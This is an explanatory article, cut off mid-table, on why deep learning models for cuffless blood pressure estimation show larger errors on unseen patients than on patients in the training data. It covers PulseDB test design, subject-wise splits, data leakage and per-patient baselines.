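# Testing physiological deep learning on unseen patients: why calibration-based and calibration-free evaluations report different errors

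## What is being estimated, and what do the two kinds of test mean?

Blood pressure is the force of the blood against the walls of the arteries. It peaks when the heart contracts (systolic blood pressure, SBP) and is lowest just before the next beat (diastolic blood pressure, DBP). Doctors state both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The usual instrument is an inflatable cuff on the upper arm, which gives a reading only when it inflates. The aim of cuffless blood pressure estimation is to obtain the same two numbers from signals that a watch or a ring can record all day. Much recent work uses deep neural networks, which are models with many layers of adjustable parameters. Researchers fit them to signals recorded from patients while another instrument measured their blood pressure.

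Researchers judge a network by its errors on recordings kept out of training. In *PulseDB*, Wang, Mohseni and colleagues (2023) call a test calibration-based if those recordings come from patients who also supplied training data, and calibration-free if they come from patients who supplied none. They found four earlier studies that had run both tests, and in all four the error was smaller on the calibration-based test. Later benchmarks, such as *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods* (2026), use the same terms.

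### The signals and the reference

A photoplethysmogram (PPG) is an optical recording of blood volume changes under the skin with each heartbeat. The sensor shines red, green or infrared light onto the skin and measures how much comes back or passes through. Hospital pulse oximeters and consumer smartwatches both work this way (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026, *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*). Skin, bone, muscle and the blood in the veins absorb a roughly constant share of the light. Only the pulsing arterial blood makes the signal vary from beat to beat, and this varying part is typically a small fraction of the total (Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2026, *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG*). A network has to infer blood pressure from the shape and timing of the pulses because a PPG doesn't measure it directly.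 The pulses also change with the stiffness of the arteries, the temperature and the fit of the sensor.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Its sharpest spike, the R-peak, comes just before the heart's main chambers contract. Combining the ECG with a fingertip PPG gives a travel time, which is the delay between the R-peak and the pulse's arrival at the finger. Higher blood pressure stiffens the arteries, so the pulse wave travels faster and the delay shortens. But the delay also includes the short lag between the electrical signal and the opening of the aortic valve, and stress or medication can change that lag even when the arteries stay the same.

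The reference values in the large hospital datasets come from an arterial line. A clinician places a thin catheter in an artery, most often at the wrist, and connects it through fluid-filled tubing to a transducer that converts pressure into an electrical signal, giving a continuous pressure curve. *How to measure blood pressure using an arterial catheter* (Saugel, Kouz and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the clinical reference method for high-risk surgical patients and the critically ill. It can still be wrong, because a transducer that sits 10 cm too high or too low shifts every reading by 7.5 mmHg. Healthy people do not normally have arterial catheters, so the patients in these datasets are people in surgery or intensive care.

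### One segment, from recording to estimate

Wang and colleagues built the PulseDB dataset from two archives. MIMIC-III holds recordings from intensive care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and VitalDB holds recordings of surgical patients at Seoul National University Hospital. They took records with an ECG, a fingertip PPG and an arterial pressure curve, and kept the longest stretch of each record in which all three had valid values. These stretches lasted from 10 seconds to 10 hours. They brought the signals to 125 samples per second and cut them into non-overlapping 10-second segments, each with 1,250 samples per signal.

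Suppose one such segment contains twelve heartbeats. An algorithm finds the peak and the trough of each beat in the arterial curve. If the twelve peaks average 121 mmHg and the twelve troughs 64 mmHg, the segment's labels are SBP 121 and DBP 64.

The segment must then pass a quality check. Wang and colleagues discarded segments with flat or saturated signals, segments whose PPG had an abnormal skew, and segments in which the aligned PPG and arterial curves correlated below 0.9. The correlation rule removes a good deal of noise, but a watch cannot apply it without an arterial line, so it will have to process signals of a kind that PulseDB excludes. According to the dataset's code repository, pulselabteam's *PulseDB*, the standard sets also contain normalised signals, so the inputs do not include the absolute height of the pulses.

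The ECG and the PPG enter the network as two channels of 1,250 numbers each. Wang and colleagues used a ResNet-18, an image network that they adapted to one-dimensional signals. It outputs a single number, so they trained one copy for SBP and another for DBP. Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, gave their networks only the PPG and trained each to output both values. In both designs, training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between output and label across all the training segments. The parameters stay fixed during testing. If the network outputs 128 for the segment above, its error in SBP is +7 mmHg.

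### Three ways to average the errors

Write $y_i$ for the reference value of segment $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the network's estimate and $n$ for the number of test segments. The mean error (ME), the standard deviation of error (SDE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) are

$$\text{ME} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

$$\text{SDE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[(\hat{y}_i - y_i) - \text{ME}\big]^2}$$

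$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

ME measures whether the estimates run high or low overall, SDE measures how widely the errors scatter, and MAE measures their average size regardless of sign. For example, a network might be tested on two segments from each of two patients. If its estimates are 8 mmHg too high on both segments from one patient and 8 mmHg too low on both from the other, the ME is 0, the MAE is 8 mmHg and the SDE is 9.2 mmHg. If they are 8 mmHg too high on all four segments, the MAE is still 8 mmHg, but the ME is 8 mmHg and the SDE is 0.

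Most authors in this field cite the blood pressure device standard of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which requires an ME within ±5 mmHg and an SDE of no more than 8 mmHg. Many machine learning papers give only the MAE, which readers cannot check against those limits.

Any of these figures should also be reported with the spread of the reference values. A global baseline, which ignores the signal and predicts the training set's average SBP for every patient, would have an ME of about −0.2 mmHg on PulseDB's calibration-free test. That looks very good, but its SDE would be 20.6 mmHg, equal to the standard deviation of SBP in that test set.

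### Splitting by segment or by person

One patient supplies many segments, so there are two ways to divide a dataset. A record-wise split divides it by segment, and one patient can land on both sides. A subject-wise split divides it by person. With four patients, ten segments each and a quarter of the data held out for testing, the result might look like this:

| Patient | Record-wise split (training / test) | Subject-wise split (training / test) |
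|---|---|---|
| A | 7 / 3 | 10 / 0 |
| B | 8 / 2 | 10 / 0 |
| C | 7 / 3 | 10 / 0 |
| D | 8 / 2 | 0 / 10 |

Both columns have 30 training segments and 10 test segments, so readers can't tell from those totals alone which split a paper used. In the record-wise split, the network has trained on seven or eight labelled segments from every person in the test, whereas in the subject-wise split it has trained on none from patient D, the only test patient. Because a single test patient may be unusually easy or hard, researchers often use leave-one-subject-out evaluation, which repeats the training and testing with each patient held out in turn.

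Potail and colleagues call subject-wise partitioning the minimum requirement for claiming that a model works on new users. Patient D still shares a hospital, a type of sensor and a recording protocol with the other three patients. An external test is more demanding because it uses patients from a dataset collected separately from the training data.

A subject-wise split is possible only if the dataset records which patient each segment came from. One of the most popular sources, the cuffless blood pressure dataset in the University of California, Irvine repository, has no patient identifiers. Wang and colleagues found different papers reporting its number of patients as 942, 4,254 and 12,000.

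### Three meanings of "calibration"

In a "calibration-based test", calibration means that the test patients also supplied training data. The training set includes labelled segments from these patients along with everyone else's, and no separate step adjusts the network to each person.

For makers of wearable devices, by contrast, calibration means fitting the device's output to a new user with a few cuff readings from that user. The review *Emerging sensing and modeling technologies for wearable and cuffless blood pressure monitoring* describes this as using a few data points to determine the person-specific constants in a model. The simplest such constant is an offset. Suppose the cuff reads 118, 119 and 117 mmHg while the uncalibrated model gives 128, 126 and 130. The model runs 10 mmHg high on average for this person, so the device subtracts 10 from every later estimate. *Context-Augmented,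 Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography (2026)* uses three such readings. The ring in *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* also gets three reference readings, alternating with two test readings.

*Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* (Bustamante-Rodríguez, Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration methods varied: some studies used a cuff, some used age, sex, weight or height, and some did not describe their method. To measure how well a cuff-calibrated device works, a researcher needs a calibrated test on new patients, who were not in the training data and who each supply a few reference readings before the test begins.

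This is easy to confuse with a calibration-based test, partly because Wang and colleagues define "calibration-based" broadly. Their definition also covers studies that train a network on some patients and then fine-tune it (train it further) on data from the test patients. For example, Potail and colleagues list a 2019 study by Slapničar and colleagues as subject-independent, with an MAE of 9.43 mmHg for SBP. Wang and colleagues' table gives that figure for a network fine-tuned on 20% of each left-out patient's data, and 15.41 mmHg without fine-tuning.

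The remaining meaning comes from statistics and concerns stated confidence. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, among all the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.8, it is right 80% of the time. Harris and colleagues write the condition as

$$\text{Prob}(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y$ the true one and $\hat{p}$ the probability that the model attaches to its prediction. For blood pressure, the equivalent is that a 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Moulaeifard and Bench (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, study calibration in this sense, with a network trained on PulseDB. A network can satisfy the condition and still be inaccurate, provided that its intervals are wide enough. Researchers usually set data aside for the adjustment and call it a calibration set, so the phrase can turn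 up even in a calibration-free experiment. Moulaeifard and colleagues list one for theirs, with 93 patients, none of whom is in the test.

### How PulseDB builds its test sets

PulseDB contains 5,245,454 segments from 5,361 patients. Wang and colleagues first selected 242 patients for a test modelled on the AAMI standard, which requires at least 85 people and minimum shares of very high and very low readings. For instance, at least 5% of the SBP values must be 160 mmHg or more. They chose between 3 and 14 segments from each of these patients to meet the quotas, and put the patients' other segments into a separate "AAMI calibration" set for researchers who want to adjust a model to these people before testing it.

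Of the remaining patients, 2,785 had at least 400 usable segments, and 400 were drawn at random from each. The roughly 2,300 with fewer were excluded. A random tenth of the 2,785 became the calibration-free test set, with all their segments. For each of the others, 360 random segments went into training and the remaining 40 into the calibration-based test.

| Set | Patients | Segments per patient | Segments in total | SBP, mean ± standard deviation (mmHg) |
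|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2,506 | 360 | 902,160 | 118.6 ± 21.0 |
| Calibration-based test | the same 2,506 | 40 | 100,240 | 118.6 ± 21.0 |
| Calibration-free test | 279 others | 400 | 111,600 | 118.8 ± 20.6 |
| AAMI test | 242 others | 3–14 | 1,340 | 131.5 ± 27.8 |

This design allows one trained network to be evaluated on both main tests. Earlier comparisons required a new data split and a newly trained network for each test, so the training data changed along with the test. Here the training data are the same and the blood pressure distributions of the two tests are nearly the same, so the main difference is whether the test patients also appear in the training data. The AAMI test also differs in having higher and more widely spread blood pressures, so its errors are not directly comparable with those from the other two tests.

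The random draw also puts test segments very close in time to training segments. Each hospital record contributes one continuous clip, and the quality check removes the bad pieces. According to *Change Point--Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation (2026)*, the remaining segments are irregularly spaced in time. Even so, for a patient with exactly 400 usable segments, the nearest remaining segments on either side of a test segment are both in the training set about four times out of five. The gaps are wider in longer recordings.

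The network in the calibration-based test has also trained on an hour of invasive blood pressure from every patient it is tested on, in 360 segments of 10 seconds each. Samsung (2023) asks users of its watch's blood pressure app to take three upper-arm cuff readings within about half an hour, and to repeat the set every 28 days. The 28-day rule also applies to the version that Samsung (2026) launched in the United States in March 2026. A PulseDB training patient therefore supplies 120 times as many reference values as a Samsung user does in four weeks, and those values come from an arterial line. Cuffs are less accurate; Saugel and colleagues note that automatic cuffs disagree with arterial lines by clinically significant amounts and tend to read too high when pressure is low.

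## How much larger is the error on patients the model has never seen?

In the closest comparison, which uses PulseDB, the average error in SBP is about 50% larger on new patients than on patients who supplied training data. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained five networks on the dataset, and they trained and tested one of them, XResNet1d101, on every combination of training and test set. XResNet1d101 is a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections that carry signals past groups of layers. The table gives its MAE in mmHg, with SBP first and DBP second.

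| Source of patients | Calibration-based test | Calibration-free test, separately trained network | Calibration-free test, same network as in the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB and MIMIC combined | 9.43 / 5.98 | 13.97 / 8.51 | 15.53 / 9.28 |
| VitalDB only | 9.09 / 6.09 | 12.70 / 8.05 | 13.92 / 8.74 |
| MIMIC only | 9.52 / 6.64 | 15.47 / 9.27 | 16.99 / 10.42 |

Between the first two columns, the SBP error rises by 4.54 mmHg (48%) on the combined data, 3.61 mmHg (40%) on VitalDB and 5.95 mmHg (just over 60%) on MIMIC. The DBP error rises by 2 to 2.6 mmHg. The calibration-based SBP errors are nearly the same in the two archives, but the calibration-free ones differ by almost 3 mmHg. One likely reason is that SBP varies more in MIMIC (standard deviation 23.0 mmHg, against 18.9 in VitalDB), so a network with no data on a patient can make larger errors there.

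The values above come from the results tables, but the abstract gives 9.0/5.8 and 13.9/8.5, which Potail and colleagues repeat. The abstract describes the 9.0/5.8 result as "with subject-specific calibration", which here means only that the test patients were also in the training data.

### One network or two

The first two columns compare two trained networks with the same architecture, loss function and schedule of 50 passes through the training data. Both training sets come from the same 902,160 PulseDB segments, but the networks differ in which segments Moulaeifard and colleagues set aside for validation. They set aside about 32 segments from every patient for the calibration-based test and every segment from 186 patients for the calibration-free test. In each case they kept the version of the network with the best validation score, so they chose the first network for its accuracy on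 familiar patients and the second for its accuracy on new ones.

The third column removes that difference by keeping the first network and changing only the test. The network's SBP error on the combined data rises 65%, from 9.43 to 15.53 mmHg. Blood pressures are nearly the same in the two tests, so they cannot explain the increase. For comparison, a global baseline has an MAE of 16.48 mmHg on the same new patients.

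A developer who intends a network for new patients would choose it by its results on new patients, and should expect an error about 4.5 mmHg above the calibration-based figure. Someone who reads an error of 9.43 mmHg in a paper and applies that same network to new patients should expect an error about 6 mmHg higher.

In the reverse test, Moulaeifard and colleagues gave the calibration-based test to the network chosen for new patients. Judging by the segment counts, about nine in ten of the patients in that test had also supplied training segments to this network. Yet its SBP error was 13.87 mmHg, almost the same as its 13.97 mmHg on new patients. On MIMIC alone, the two errors were 15.16 and 15.47 mmHg. Testing on mostly familiar patients gave a clearly lower error only on VitalDB, at 10.90 mmHg against 12.70 mmHg.

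So an overlap between training and test patients does not always lower the error. The most likely reason is that the model version was chosen by validation on new patients, which favours a version that has not yet fitted the individual training patients closely. The shallow LeNet1D, one of the other four networks, also did no better on familiar patients (14.66 mmHg, against 13.88 on new ones).

Another team found nearly the same error on new VitalDB patients with a different network, UTransBPNet, which used the ECG as well as the PPG. *Validation of deep learning models for cuffless blood pressure estimation* (2024) describes a ten-fold subject-wise test on 2,154 patients, in which each tenth of the patients served once as the test group. The MAE was 12.46 mmHg for SBP and 8.19 for DBP, within 0.3 mmHg of the benchmark's 12.70 and 8.05. The study has no matching record-wise test, so it supports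 the benchmark's error on new patients but can't help estimate how much larger that error is. Its patients also come from the same hospital archive as the benchmark's, and many are probably the same people.

### Two comparisons from before PulseDB

Wang and colleagues found four earlier studies with both calibration-based and calibration-free tests. For the calibration-based result, two of the studies fine-tuned a network on data from the test patients. The other two compared a record-wise split with a subject-wise split of the same dataset.

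Aguirre and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent network on PPG segments from 1,131 intensive care patients. The SBP error was 12.08 mmHg when they held out a random fifth of the segments and 14.39 mmHg when they held out a fifth of the patients. Yan and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on the ECG and PPG of 604 patients. In ten-fold cross-validation, their SBP error was 3.09 mmHg with a record-wise split and 12.49 mmHg with a subject-wise split.

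In the Yan study, the correlation between estimated and reference SBP fell from 0.97 on familiar patients to 0.22 on new ones. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates and reference values fall exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in SBP that a straight-line relation with the estimates can account for, which fell from about 94% to about 5%.

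The increase was 2.3 mmHg in one study and 9.4 mmHg in the other, perhaps partly because the number of segments per patient differed. The totals that Wang and colleagues give work out to about 6 segments per patient in Aguirre's dataset and about 200 in Yan's. In a ten-fold record-wise split, a typical patient in Yan's dataset would have about 180 labelled segments in the training set and 20 in the test set. But the two teams also used different signals and networks, so the difference cannot be attributed to segment count alone. In both studies, the training data also changed with the split.

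### Published networks, retrained under both splits

Fritzsche and Senner (2026), in *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality*, revisited Yan's network and a PPG-only network by Hsu and colleagues (2020). Hsu and colleagues had reported an SBP error of 3.21 mmHg and a correlation of 0.977, but had not clearly described how they divided their patients.

Fritzsche and Senner trained both networks, and several smaller ones, on MIMIC-BP, which contains thirty 30-second segments from each of 1,524 intensive care patients. They cut the segments into non-overlapping 2-second windows. In the first experiment, they assigned each patient to the training, validation or test set and could not reproduce the high correlations and low errors of the original papers. Their results were in the range of earlier studies that had also kept patients separate. In the second experiment, they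 allowed each patient's data to appear in all three sets, and they reproduced the published pattern of very good results.

Fritzsche and Senner used the same dataset and networks in both experiments, so their comparison tests the effect of the split more directly than a comparison between papers. Their results are harder to compare with those of the original papers because they used different data, filters and training settings from Yan and Hsu. Fritzsche and Senner warn that leakage (the presence of the same patients' data in training and test sets) cannot explain the whole difference. They also used a single random seed, so the results do not show how much the errors would vary between training runs.

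The split also affected the ranking of the networks. When the same patients appeared in all three sets, Hsu's network had the lowest error, 2.1 mmHg below Yan's. Its lead over Yan's shrank to 0.19 mmHg when no patient appeared in more than one set, and one of Fritzsche and Senner's own networks, which is far smaller, had an error 0.83 mmHg lower than Hsu's. Someone choosing a network for new patients from the leaky results would therefore have picked Hsu's over a more accurate one.

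Short windows make the leak worse because neighbouring windows are so similar. In one 30-second segment that Fritzsche and Senner examined, SBP had a standard deviation of only 0.76 mmHg between 2-second windows, compared with 14.50 mmHg across the 30 segments of a single patient. If some windows from a segment are in the training set and the rest are in the test set, a network can get very close to the right answer by matching a test window to its neighbours, without learning how pulse shape relates to pressure.

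### Blood pressure from the ECG alone

The difference also appears in models other than neural networks and in recordings made outside hospitals. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ECG alone is enough to estimate blood pressure. They used 124,427 recordings from 7,412 people who had measured themselves at home with a single-lead ECG device and an arm cuff. They labelled each 30-second recording with the average of the cuff readings taken within 3.5 minutes of it.

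The team computed 278 features from each ECG, such as heart rate and the intervals between parts of the heartbeat. They added the person's age and the time between the ECG and the cuff reading, then fitted separate ensembles of decision trees for men and women. The table gives the MAE in mmHg for the best model in each case, with the correlation in brackets.

| | Record-wise split | Subject-wise split |
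|---|---|---|
| SBP, men | 9.93 (0.59) | 11.82 (0.29) |
| SBP, women | 10.70 (0.58) | 12.59 (0.35) |
| DBP, men | 6.23 (0.63) | 7.62 (0.37) |
| DBP, women | 6.39 (0.65) | 8.03 (0.38) |

The SBP error is 1.89 mmHg higher with the subject-wise split for both sexes, an increase of 18 or 19%. The correlations fall by a much larger percentage. On new people, the models were less than 1 mmHg better than a global baseline. Mousavi and colleagues concluded that blood pressure cannot be reliably estimated from the ECG.

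The two experiments differed in more than how they split the data. The subject-wise experiment used no more than six recordings per person. The record-wise experiment had no such limit, and one person in the dataset had 3,689 pairs of ECG and cuff readings. The number of test recordings from men rose from 20,107 to 100,830. People who measured themselves very often therefore count for much more in the record-wise errors, and the 1.89 mmHg combines the effect of the split with the effect of this weighting. The best type of model also changed in some rows, for example from a random forest to CatBoost for SBP in women.

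The increase is much smaller than in Yan's study. The home recordings were taken at least 30 seconds apart, often on different occasions, so they probably resemble each other less than slices of one continuous hospital recording do.

### Four datasets with different amounts of repetition

González, Hsieh and Chen (2023) report results that fit the same explanation in *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram*, which covers four PPG datasets. They tested one model from each of three categories, once with a random split that let a person's segments fall into different sets and once without that leak. All three models had lower errors with the leak, on every error measure used.

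The difference was largest on the UCI and BCG datasets, which contain many consecutive segments from the same person, and blood pressure barely changes from one segment to the next. In the processed versions that Moulaeifard and colleagues describe, BCG has 3,063 segments from 40 mostly healthy people, or about 77 per person. PPGBP, another of the four datasets, has fewer than 3 per person, so a random split leaves a network far fewer training segments from which to recognise each person in the test set.

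With the stricter split, the errors were again well above 10 mmHg in most cases. Moulaeifard and colleagues reprint the benchmark's results for two residual networks:

| Dataset | ResNet, SBP / DBP | SpectroResNet, SBP / DBP |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 17.46 / 8.33 | 17.29 / 9.73 |
| UCI | 16.59 / 8.30 | 21.92 / 10.21 |
| PPGBP | 13.62 / 8.61 | 11.01 / 8.46 |
| BCG | 12.20 / 7.76 | 9.89 / 6.29 |

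González and colleagues changed the split within each dataset and kept the data source the same. The datasets themselves differ in almost everything, including patient health, segment length and the spread of blood pressure, so comparing rows does not show which dataset suits a network best. The UCI row needs extra caution because that dataset has no patient identifiers. A researcher can at best keep each recording in one set, and a patient with two recordings may still end up in both the training and test sets.

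### Why errors of about 2 mmHg do not belong in the same ranking

Many papers report errors far below those in the tables above. Wang and colleagues list 17 deep learning studies, six of which report an SBP error under 3 mmHg. Potail and colleagues add two newer studies, Pan and colleagues (2024) at 2.16 mmHg and Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) at 1.88 mmHg. In a simple ranking, these would beat XResNet1d101 by about 7 mmHg, even on its easier test.

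Such a ranking would mix different tasks. Neither of the two recent papers reports a subject-wise split, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not fully disclose their dataset. Two of the six older studies, with errors of 2.30 and 2.33 mmHg, used the UCI dataset, which lacks patient identifiers, so nobody can confirm that the test patients were new. Other errors reported on UCI are much higher. Kachuee and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, reported an SBP error of 11.17 mmHg in 2017. Their method was older, but nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the later improvement came from better models and how much from having the same patients in the training and test sets.

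PPG2ABP, a well-known model by Ibtehaz and colleagues (2022), reconstructs the whole arterial pressure curve from a PPG. Its published errors on UCI data are 5.73 mmHg for SBP and 3.45 for DBP. These are not among the lowest in the field, but they are less than half those of the best PulseDB networks on new patients. In *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) examined how Ibtehaz and colleagues had prepared the data. According to Potail and colleagues, the source code cut the recordings into overlapping 10-second windows and then divided the windows at random.

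Mehta and colleagues distinguish two problems that a split like this can cause: data overlap, where the training and test sets share part of the same signal, and domain overlap, where they contain different signals from the same patient. Suppose a new 10-second window starts every 5 seconds, so each window shares half its signal with the one before and half with the one after. If a researcher holds out a random tenth of the windows, about 99% of the test windows will have at least one neighbour in the training set. The network will have trained on half or all of the signal in each of those windows, with nearly the same label.

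PulseDB's calibration-based test has domain overlap but no data overlap, because its segments do not share any signal. Its error is still above 9 mmHg. This suggests that sharing patients is not enough to bring the error down to 2 mmHg in a large and varied group, and that the lowest published errors also depend on something else, possibly overlapping or adjacent windows.

Dataset size is another factor. Wang and colleagues compared 15 studies and found that the standard deviation of the error tended to be larger in studies with more patients. The relation was moderate for SBP and strong for DBP. The two lowest SBP errors in their list, 0.93 and 1.20 mmHg, come from studies of 39 and 48 patients.

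Several studies also removed the more difficult cases by excluding every segment with a DBP below 60 mmHg, partly to discard bad recordings. The average DBP in PulseDB is about 62 mmHg, so the same rule would remove much of that dataset and narrow the range of pressures to estimate.

A result near 2 mmHg is not necessarily wrong, since the team may have kept training and test patients separate without saying so. Readers can look for a second test by the same team. In Yan and colleagues' second test, the error rose from 3.09 to 12.49 mmHg. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whom Potail and colleagues also review, reported an SBP error of 3.80 mmHg on a public dataset and then tested their network on 26 other people. They reported only correlations for the second test, 0.96 for SBP and 0.74 for DBP. A correlation stays the same if every estimate is 20 mmHg too high, so these figures do not show how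 large the errors on the new people were.

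## How much of the difference comes from knowing each patient's usual level?

Knowing each patient's usual blood pressure, even without any signal, is enough to lower the error by about as much as the difference between the two tests. *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with two predictors that ignore the PPG, using the VitalDB part of PulseDB. The global baseline predicts the median of the training set for every patient, and its MAE for SBP was about 14.9 mmHg on both tests. The per-patient baseline predicts each patient's own median, and its MAE was 10.72 mmHg, about 4.2 mmHg lower. None of the 17 models got below 12 mmHg on new patients.

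### Three parts of a blood pressure reading

Write $y_{ij}$ for the reference value of segment $j$ from patient $i$. It has three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + w_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the population mean, $a_i$ is the patient's average minus that mean, and $w_{ij}$ is the segment's value minus the patient's average. If the population mean is 118 mmHg and a patient averages 140 mmHg, a segment at 150 mmHg is 118 + 22 + 10.

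The last part averages zero within each patient, so the variances add up:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_w^2$$

The share of the variance that comes from differences between patients is the intraclass correlation, $\rho = \sigma_a^2 / \sigma^2$.

A global baseline predicts $\mu$ and misses by $a_i + w_{ij}$, so its errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A per-patient baseline predicts $\mu + a_i$ and misses only by $w_{ij}$, so its errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. If the errors $e$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the expected MAE is

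$$E|e| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/(2s^2)}\,dx = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,s$$

### The expected errors on PulseDB

Wang and colleagues report that average SBP per patient has a standard deviation of 17.15 mmHg across PulseDB's patients. The standard deviation within each patient averages 11.87 mmHg, and itself has a standard deviation of 6.26 mmHg across patients. Because variances add, unlike standard deviations, the within-patient figure to use for this calculation is the root mean square, $\sqrt{11.87^2 + 6.26^2} \approx 13.4$ mmHg.

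The total standard deviation is then $\sqrt{17.15^2 + 13.4^2} \approx 21.8$ mmHg, close to the 22.1 mmHg that Wang and colleagues report for all segments. Multiplying 21.8 and 13.4 by $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ gives an expected MAE of 17.4 mmHg for the global baseline and 10.7 mmHg for the per-patient baseline.

The table repeats the calculation for DBP and for VitalDB. The VitalDB standard deviations come from the limits of agreement that Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues report for their baselines on the calibration-based test. These limits lie 1.96 times the SDE on either side of the mean error. All values except the patient share are in mmHg.

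| | SD between patients | SD within patients | Patient share of variance | Expected MAE, global / per-patient | Measured MAE, global / per-patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PulseDB, SBP | 17.2 | 13.4 | 62% | 17.4 / 10.7 | 16.66 / none published |
| PulseDB, DBP | 10.8 | 7.5 | 67% | 10.5 / 6.0 | 9.85 / none published |
| VitalDB, SBP | 12.3 | 14.3 | 43% | 15.0 / 11.4 | 14.91 / 10.72 |
| VitalDB, DBP | 9.2 | 7.8 | 58% | 9.6 / 6.3 | 9.52 / 5.78 |

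The measured global baselines for PulseDB come from the earlier benchmark by Moulaeifard and colleagues. They are slightly lower than expected because blood pressure varies a little less in the test sets than in the full dataset. With the test set's own standard deviation of 21.0 mmHg, the formula gives 16.8 mmHg for SBP, almost exactly the measured value.

The per-patient figure is less certain because the calculation assumes every patient's pressure varies equally. If some patients vary more than others, the expected MAE follows the plain average of 11.87 mmHg and falls to 9.5 mmHg. Such differences between patients probably explain why both measured per-patient baselines on VitalDB are below the expected ones. On the other hand, the PulseDB summary includes patients with short recordings, whose pressure had little time to change, while the main test sets exclude them. The expected 10.7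 mmHg on PulseDB therefore matches the measured 10.72 mmHg on VitalDB partly by coincidence.

XResNet1d101 had an SBP error of 9.43 mmHg on PulseDB's calibration-based test. That is 43% below the global baseline, but it might be only slightly better than predicting each patient's own average.

### Which models beat the per-patient baseline?

On familiar VitalDB patients, all 17 models had smaller errors than the global baseline for both SBP and DBP. But nine of the 17 had a larger SBP error than the per-patient baseline. A hospital that already had an hour of readings from these patients would have had a smaller SBP error using each patient's median than using any of those nine models.

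The best model was a version of XResNet1d50 that estimates its own uncertainty along with the blood pressure. Its final prediction is the average of 100 runs, each with a different random part of the network switched off. Its error was 7.99 mmHg for SBP, 25% below the per-patient baseline, and 5.09 mmHg for DBP, 12% below the baseline's 5.78. Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues write that no other model beat the per-patient baseline for DBP. Their results table is inconsistent on this point, because it lists a small network called PPNet with a DBP error of 5.58 mmHg, which is below the baseline, but a scaled error of 1.01, which would put it just above.

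The scaled error (mean absolute scaled error, MASE) is a model's MAE divided by the MAE of a baseline:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A scaled error of 1 means the model is no better than the baseline. On new patients, where the global baseline is the right comparison, the lowest scaled error was 0.83, so the best models removed 17% of that baseline's error.

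González and colleagues adapted this measure to blood pressure in *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram* and found a similar range. With their stricter split, the best scaled errors for SBP on the four datasets were 0.80, 0.89, 0.93 and 0.94. Scaling can also reverse a comparison between datasets. Their ResNet had a lower SBP error on BCG (12.20 mmHg) than on PPGBP (13.62), but the global baseline's error was 12.30 on BCG and 16.38 on PPGBP. The network therefore removed 17% of the baseline's error on PPGBP and less than 1% on BCG, where the patients' pressures differ less.

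For SBP on VitalDB, the global baseline was within 5 mmHg of the reference for 21% of estimates, and the best network on new patients was within that range for 26%. The per-patient baseline, which doesn't use the PPG, reached 34%, and the best network on familiar patients reached 48%.

### The same problem in mood tracking

Researchers who predict mood from phone data have had this problem for years. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) used phone location data to predict daily stress and happiness in two groups of 15 and 31 people. Models fitted to each person had much lower errors than a population baseline, but they were no better than always guessing that person's usual state. When classifying days as happy or not, the models were wrong about 18.7% of the time, compared with about 16.5% for the guess.

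DeMasi and colleagues also reviewed similar studies and found that about 77% did not compare their algorithms with a personal baseline. For some mood measures, a person's own average accounts for more than 80% of the variance, so even a useless algorithm can look impressive. *An example of how false conclusions could be made* (2017) therefore says that an algorithm has to beat both the population baseline and the personal baseline, and that beating the first does not show that it beats the second.

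DeMasi and colleagues proposed measuring the improvement with "user lift", the error of the personal baseline minus the error of the model. For the best VitalDB network, the average lift works out to 2.7 mmHg for SBP and 0.7 mmHg for DBP. They recommend calculating lift separately for each person, because the average can be positive even if the model does worse than the personal baseline for some people.

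### How much of the variation do the networks explain?

The limits of agreement allow a comparison in terms of variance. The factor of 1.96 cancels, so the share of a baseline's error variance that a model removes is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\text{LoA}_{\text{model}}}{\text{LoA}_{\text{baseline}}}\right)^2$$

For SBP on VitalDB, the limits are ±36.94 mmHg for the global baseline and ±28.01 mmHg for the per-patient baseline. For the best network, they are ±22.44 mmHg on familiar patients and ±30.55 mmHg on new ones. The table gives the resulting shares for this network and three others.

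| Network | Familiar patients, against global baseline | Familiar patients, against per-patient baseline | New patients, against global baseline |
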